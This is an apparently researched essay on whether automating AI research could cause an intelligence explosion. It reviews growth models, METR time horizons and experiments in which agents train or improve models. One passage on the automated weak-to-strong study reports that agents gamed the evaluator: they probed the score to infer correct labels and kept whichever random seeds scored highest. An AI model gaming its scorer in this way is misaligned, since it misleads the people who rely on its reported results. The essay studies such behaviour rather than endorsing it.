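Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, mostly because it judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible. Those ceilings depend on giving labour and compute equal weight. With the two-thirds weight for compute from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 drops from 32 to about 8. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software gains alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year despite these bottlenecks.

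### Why an explosion needs shrinking cycles

Even with plenty of chips, a company has to wait for its training runs, which are usually the longest single step in a development cycle. Suppose a run takes three months and the work around it takes another three. If AI researchers cut the time for that work to zero, the company would go from two cycles a year to four, but it couldn't go faster without shortening the run.

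Eth and Davidson identify two major obstacles to a software-driven explosion, fixed experiment compute and training time, and think both have plausible workarounds. One way to reduce training time is to use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. With a training method four times as efficient, a three-month run could reach the same capability in about three weeks, though the company would give up the stronger model a full-length run could have produced. Another is to keep improving an existing model through further training and better tools instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can be taken.

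In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University calculates how such delays change the shape of growth. In the usual equations, an r above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote, a date by which software quality passes every finite level. This happens in the calculation where infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months.

Ord starts from a general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where the speed of improvement can depend on the level A in any way. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

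t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows, A has a vertical asymptote at t*. The integral equals 1 when f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, but it is infinite when f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

The equation for full automation is dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β). Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, but in estimates of returns to research effort, r means λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. The chess values give a λ/β of 0.83 and an exponent of 0.91. The averages that Chan and colleagues use give 1.39 for both because β is close to 1.

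With a power of A on the right-hand side, all growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A.

Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, whereas exponential growth from the same point (dA/dt = A) would give 5.4, 15 and 40. A still stays finite at every date, because the integral is infinite. Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, which duplicated work or harder problems could easily rule out.

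In practice, AI development may run in separate cycles, in which a company improves its AI, uses the improved AI in research, and only then gets the next improvement. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so progress cannot have a vertical asymptote, however fast the gains grow. Ord proves that an asymptote requires cycle times to shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, and that the gains must not shrink so fast that their total stays finite.

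Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the next take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the same process reaches that limit after just under four years. Speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. It no longer becomes infinite within four years, but this would still be an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard.

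This resembles the path Ord finds plausible, in which capability grows exponentially at a human pace while people do the research. As AI takes over the research, development cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided each cycle still improves capability by a constant proportion. Eventually capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

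Most models track doubling time, which can obscure the limit set by the length of a development cycle. In the calculation that reaches a tenfold pace after 17 months, the ninth doubling of software takes about two weeks. If improvements reached the research department only every six months, each cycle at that point would have to deliver about 13 doublings, an 8,000-fold gain. That pace is far more believable if most gains come from new code and algorithms that a company can use within days.

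The feedback loops in AI development take very different amounts of time. Ord estimates that a new generation of chip-making technology takes decades, better pretraining (a model's main training stage) takes months, and better scaffolding takes seconds. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a model good at research, and they probably run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

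Ord also shows that measurements of the current pace cannot settle whether growth has a vertical asymptote. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, growth is faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern does not produce an asymptote. The answer depends on the entire future course of f(A) and of the generation times, so an elasticity above 1 over some period is only limited evidence for an explosion. The absence of an asymptote would not guarantee safety, since even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

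### Gain, delay and growing difficulty

A company's feedback loop can start to amplify improvements well before anyone sees a sharp acceleration. Burtsev (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* by considering how the effect of a small extra improvement changes as it passes around the loop. The effect grows if each pass returns more than the last and dies away if each returns less.

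The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χ × a / h.

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and h is the productivity lost because further progress has become harder (Burtsev writes σ for h). Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, half of that gain survives, and the same improvement makes the next one 2% harder. Then R is 3/2 = 1.5, and the loop amplifies improvements.

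R is close to the r in the growth equation. If capability is the logarithm of software quality and AI does all the research, a corresponds to λ and h to β, so R equals r when nothing is lost (χ = 1). Burtsev's version adds leakage and delay. A company whose AI systems produce good ideas faster than anyone can check them has a low χ, and its loop may fade even though its models do excellent research.

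The delay limits the speed of amplification but does not affect whether R is above 1. With a delay of τ years, small improvements grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, they grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however much compute or staff the company adds. Halving the delay raises the limit to about fivefold a year.

In the basic model, raising the baseline research speed does not change R. When R is just above 1, amplification is so slow that it looks like an ordinary speedup.

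Burtsev simulates feedback of several strengths, with a six-month delay and a fixed limit on what current methods can achieve. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as halfway to that limit and superintelligence as 80% of the way.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
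| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured a directly, so these results are not forecasts. With a at 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a at 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI, because progress gets harder near the limit. A new research paradigm could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

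Measuring one company may also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and each gets another 0.25 from each of the other two through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined R is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so improvements amplify across the industry even though each company's own loop would fade.

### What to measure

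How a company divides its compute between running AI researchers and running experiments could reveal σ. As AI researchers get cheaper, their share of the company's research spending should grow if they can substitute for experiments and shrink if they cannot. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute running coding models suggests substitution, but price was not the only change, because those models also became much more useful. Total compute is also growing fast enough that it could hide a shortage of experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

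A company could check how well small experiments predict large runs by recording the size of the test behind each change to its training method and whether the benefit held at full scale. If the tests whose results held at full scale kept getting smaller relative to the largest run, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle.

Training runs are easier to time, but a shorter run may reflect a more efficient method or a decision to release a weaker model sooner. A run's length is therefore informative only together with the compute used and the capability reached. A company could also shorten its development cycle without shortening its longest runs by moving effort from pretraining to later training stages.

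Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Companies should measure the time from a research gain to its use in further research, which can come well before a public release. Burtsev used half a year as a plausible, unmeasured figure. Companies would also need to report the gain per cycle, because they can shorten their cycles just by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Twelve monthly improvements of 2% compound to 27% in a year, while two half-yearly improvements of 20% compound to 44%.

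## A model with two conditions, wider ability and cheaper AI labour

Most estimates of r apply to a company where AI already does all the research, and no company has reached that point. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead asks whether AI is taking over research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating while people still do some of the work.

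In the usual growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The alternative is to split AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute (the compute that runs finished models). The numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

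### Why neither improvement works alone

The table uses Tadepalli's formula to compare a company's research output with what its human staff would produce alone, when its AI systems can do 50%, 90% or 99% of research tasks. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. It is 0.61, so the tasks are complements.

| AI labour, compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
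|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Better efficiency moves a company down the table, because the same chips supply more AI labour. But if AI can do only half the tasks, output never exceeds 5.9 times the human level, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this limit a Baumol effect.

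Better capability moves a company to the right. With 10 times as much AI labour as human labour, output can't rise above 11, the sum of human labour (1) and AI labour (10). An AI system that can do 99% of tasks rather than 90% has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, the AI workforce stays the same size and can't keep up with problems that get harder.

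### The two conditions as growth rates

Both improvements have to outrun the rising difficulty of research. Tadepalli shows that this requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the share of work that only people can do shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort.

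Efficiency returns are the familiar r, measured on the cost of running AI. Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling in the table's last row doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The closer σ is to 1, the less the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest, so slower automation is enough.

The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. In Tadepalli's equations, people always do some of the work. If AI could do everything, the human bottleneck would disappear, and only the efficiency condition would remain.

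### From time horizons to a share of the work

Nobody outside the companies has a list showing which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the speed of automation from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in their successful attempts. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to show how each system's success rate varies with task length. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI system works. AI systems are typically several times faster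 than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and gives doubling times of 196 days for 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

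To turn horizons into a share of the work, Tadepalli makes two main assumptions. One is that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The other is that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T hours is proportional to

T^(−k).

Tadepalli estimates k from the METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions and gets 1.31. Each time the horizon doubles, AI then takes over about 60% of the remaining human work, leaving 2^(−1.31) ≈ 40%. If people did 30% of the work when the horizon was eight hours, they would do 12% at 16 hours and about 5% at 32 hours.

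This calculation needs only the growth rate of the horizon, not its level, which is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

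The estimate of k is much weaker. It comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, less than half the horizon Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, which means each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work. Issues from open-source projects give a k of 1.87, or 73% per doubling, but the developers had been asked to choose short issues.

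METR's tasks also look unrepresentative of research. About 74% of the working time in Tadepalli's sample is spent on tasks longer than four hours. With a k of 1.31, a 40-hour horizon would leave people less than 4% of the work. Yet Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Tadepalli's result does not depend directly on the level of automation, but it does depend on k, which comes from METR's tasks.

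### What the calibration finds

Tadepalli puts six quantities into the two ratios. The growth rates appear here as yearly multiples.

| Quantity | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 1.5–7.5 |
| Research staff | 2.4 times a year | 1.9–3.2 |
| Time horizon | 6.9 times a year | 4.8–10.6 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% |
| Task-length exponent k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
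| Elasticity σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Software's share matters because larger training runs produced the rest of the growth in time horizons. If training compute stayed fixed, the horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131.

The ratios use the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. The efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability,

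(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. In other words, the work that only people can do would have to shrink by about 28.5% a year, and the estimate is that software progress shrinks it by 69%.

Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

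Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. This result is more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1. A single pessimistic assumption doesn't make the capability condition fail. Lowering either k to 0.52 or σ to zero leaves capability returns at about 1.4, while doing both reduces them to about 0.5.

The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. Both conditions hold in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

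The central value for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates:

| Estimate | Growth per year (log points) | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed science-exam score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
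| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the exam estimate measures the cost of running AI, and it relies on the prices of a small set of open-weight models over about a year and a half. Raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But those declines also reflect cheaper chips, pricing changes, and extra training compute that companies used to make models cheaper to run.

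### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it. For example, leaving out the lowest of the four efficiency estimates raises the central efficiency returns to 1.26, and the efficiency condition then holds in about 70% of draws instead of 56%. That estimate could reasonably be left out because it concerns training rather than running models, or kept because gains that depend on scale may need growing compute.

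The growth rates also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the exam-based efficiency figures run from April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli measures past research effort by staff growth alone, so both returns would be lower if AI had already added a lot of labour.

Nor do the draws allow for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

### One length threshold for every task

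Task length only partly predicts which tasks AI can do. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Performance is also uneven in real AI research. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

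AI systems are particularly weak at tasks that require judgement. METR's November 2026 tests included designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a computer can't check the answers. If people keep doing the judgement tasks while time horizons on programming tasks keep doubling, the human share will no longer shrink as fast as Tadepalli estimates.

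*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with company data on real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's calculation, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October. This finding rests on only a few months of data. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability condition still holds unless the doubling time for real research exceeds about 450 days.

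METR's trend since 2023 also includes a stretch where the time horizon was easy to raise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's trend starts with GPT-4, at about three and a half minutes. But the easy stretch can't explain the later growth from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of under four months.

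### Quality, cost and experiments

Within a single task, Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so an AI system that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately for much less compute. This brings back the problem of replacing Radford with students, at least for a task such as choosing research directions. Tadepalli acknowledges that this also leaves out a possible route to an explosion, in which AI develops better research judgement than any person. The cost of reaching a fixed exam score does not measure how much such judgement would be worth.

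The model leaves out compute for experiments. In practice, AI researchers and experiments would compete for the same chips, so a company could not devote its whole stock to either. Counting experiment compute as an input gives the high end of Tadepalli's range for research effort, where efficiency returns fall to 0.8 and the efficiency condition fails.

Recent progress doesn't settle whether experiments would hold research back. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since extra labour has already helped that much. The speed-up doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always found more plausible.

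If Tadepalli is right about efficiency, a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could focus on limiting efficiency returns. At the central estimate, cutting them by about 6% would be enough, however fast capability improved. At the top of the 95% interval, the cut would have to be about 60%. The government would need a much better measurement of these returns before it could set such a limit.

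### Automating hardware research as well

Computing power can grow over a longer period. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, including research on software and hardware. Better software makes AI workers more productive in every kind of research, including chip design. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

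In the simplest version of the model, explosive growth requires AI to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished much less than those in other sectors. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In one simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

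These thresholds are low because the simplest version sets the elasticity between tasks (σ) to 1, so the tasks left to humans never cap output. If AI can do 13% of tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by 1,000^0.13 ≈ 2.5, and adding more labour keeps raising it. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, no amount of AI labour could raise output above 1.4 times the human level.

Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks of this kind are important. They describe an "endogenous dampening", in which each increase in AI labour adds less because people still do the remaining tasks. But they also show that growth can stay explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition is the same requirement for software alone, expressed as a measurable rate. The efficiency condition is easier to meet when hardware is part of the loop, since new chips can also enlarge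 the AI workforce. An explosion could then happen in cases where software alone falls short, but it would have to wait for chip factories and data centres to be built. If the feedback is only just above the threshold, growth can still take many decades to become dramatic.

Neither model identifies which tasks will resist automation, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on this or on how much those tasks would slow research. Anthropic has some early data of this kind. It divided its model-development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. But it published only the totals, so Tadepalli had to use METR's test tasks.

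## AI systems that already improve parts of AI development

AI systems have already sped up training code, trained other models and chosen research experiments. Such a case is stronger or weaker evidence for an explosion depending on which step the AI did, who chose the goal and checked the result, how large the gain was, and whether it made the next round of improvement faster. The gains in the five cases below are often large, but only one clearly reached the system that produced it, and that gain was a 1% cut in training time.

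### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses the company's Gemini models to improve computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person starts by supplying instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Gemini then proposes changes, the evaluator scores the resulting programs, and the best ones go into a database used for the next round of proposals.

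AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training code. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made one piece of code (a kernel) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a system built on Gemini made Gemini faster to train.

It was a small gain, though. A three-month training run would finish about 22 hours sooner. Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and a tripling takes

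ln 3 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 109

successive savings of 1%. One of them is therefore worth a little over three days of ordinary software progress.

The next round gains even less. Even if the saving made every part of AI research 1% faster, which is a very generous assumption, an improvement that would have taken a year to find would arrive less than four days early. Further work on the same kernel could save at most about another 4% of training time, because if a 23% speedup saves 1% overall, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time to begin with.

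AlphaEvolve's larger saving is in engineers' time. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Its follow-up a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a memory cache, work that had previously taken people months. The follow-up gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Faster engineering helps every later round of development, but the speedup comes from having AlphaEvolve, not from AlphaEvolve improving itself.

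People also still choose the problems AlphaEvolve works on. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces of code where a speedup would matter most. Describing a problem to AlphaEvolve can also be hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

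*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's safety researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But the researchers had to design the environment, work out why results on unseen data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, fix compute bottlenecks and run it again.

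### Agents that train other models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Karpathy chose the measure, wrote the instructions and left an agent running for about two days on nanochat, his small-model project. He reported that it found about 20 useful changes, which also worked on a larger version of the model. Together they cut the training time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent ran on a commercial model, which the experiment did not change.

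*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a larger job: post-training, the stage that turns a raw "base" model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent got one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It got no training data or starter code, so it had to find or make its own.

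In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short programs. Its first training attempt timed out after almost six hours, so Claude cut the training data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and started again. The model had solved none of the problems in a small initial test, and after training it solved 37%. The fees for using Claude were under $5.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%. The base models started at 7.5%, and the official assistants that companies had built from the same base models scored 51.1%. The average makes the agent look more capable than the individual benchmarks do:

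| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
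| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises a base model's score without any training. Ten hours of training by the best agent raised scores by about as much, except on function calling. Much of the improvement from the agents' training of these models may therefore have come from the models learning how to format an answer.

On function calling, some agents beat the official versions, scoring 89% against 67% for one model and 91% against 84% for another. Rank and colleagues caution that companies train their assistants for many uses, whereas the agents had a single target.

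These results are from March 2026. Later systems have scored higher by adding structure around the agent, such as a shared record of which datasets have worked, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). In all this work, people chose the models and benchmarks, and the training did not improve the agents that carried it out.

### Automated researchers on a problem with a score

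Post-training mostly uses known methods, but in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, then a method that gets it to 75% with the teacher's labels scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a total cost of about $18,000.

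The agents had advantages in this comparison. Two people working for seven days had at most 336 hours between them, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct answer to a question by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

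The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used, so gaming does not fully explain the result. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for coding. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. This was the only attempt to apply a discovery to a Claude model, and they suspect that they implemented the method poorly.

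The researchers gave each agent the problem, the data, the score and a different broad direction to explore. Agents without directions mostly pursued the same few ideas, improved more slowly and ended with lower scores.

Research ideas from humans may already matter less to AI agents than they did. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference to the results. These agents also began with a shared survey of the literature, so the newer model may not be the only reason the idea made no difference.

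After 6.4 hours on average, the best agent methods also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

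### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A company with a fixed stock of chips could still make faster progress if its AI systems chose better experiments. Forethought expected large gains from this but had no measurement of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) now provides one.

The researchers separate choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a second model (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code, and the tested model reads the results and decides what to try next. There are eight tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining or making a model resist adversarial prompts, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. The best human attempt at each task served as the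 baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the number of chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score divided by the number the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

To see what this could do for the feedback loop, suppose that the multiplier carried over fully to a company's own research and that research speed grows with compute to the power 0.45, as in Redwood Research's calculation. Research would then go

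2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45

times as fast as with human experts choosing the experiments. That would be a much larger effect than AlphaEvolve's 1%.

But the multiplier probably would not carry over fully to frontier research. TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip and come with a quick, reliable score, which frontier researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A similar drop for Opus 5.5 would leave about 1.13, and research would go only about 6% faster. This figure is pessimistic because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. With only four tasks, the drop was also not statistically significant.

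The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. These trends can differ because progress on a task slows over time. Suppose an expert gets 98% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that is 2% better at every point matches the expert's final score in half the time, so its multiplier is 2, though its own final result is only 2% better. The three-month doubling time therefore reflects gains in how quickly models reach roughly expert-level results, and is much weaker evidence of how far they can go beyond them.

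Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not reward invention. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts measured at the start how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

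TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems, and models do worse on tests that come closer to measuring this. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete ideas. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

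### Why checkable work comes first

A computer could score the result in all of these cases. An automated search improves by trying many candidates and keeping the good ones, so it only works if they can be scored quickly. A five-minute training run with an automatic score allows 288 attempts a day on one machine. A laboratory experiment that needs two weeks for cells to grow allows 26 attempts a year. A more capable model can choose better experiments, but it can't make the cells grow faster.

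In mathematics and coding, models can also train on those of their own attempts that pass a check, so a company can use compute to produce training data. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 the internet will probably not supply new data fast enough to sustain today's pace of progress. They expect AI research to overcome this limit more easily than most fields, because agents can change something, run a test and see whether it helped. In biology, models may have to learn from real experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive.

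AI could get much better at AI research while improving far more slowly at medicine or chemistry. How far skill carries over from fields where results are easy to check to other fields is still an open question. If skill carries over well, the shortage of biological data would matter less.

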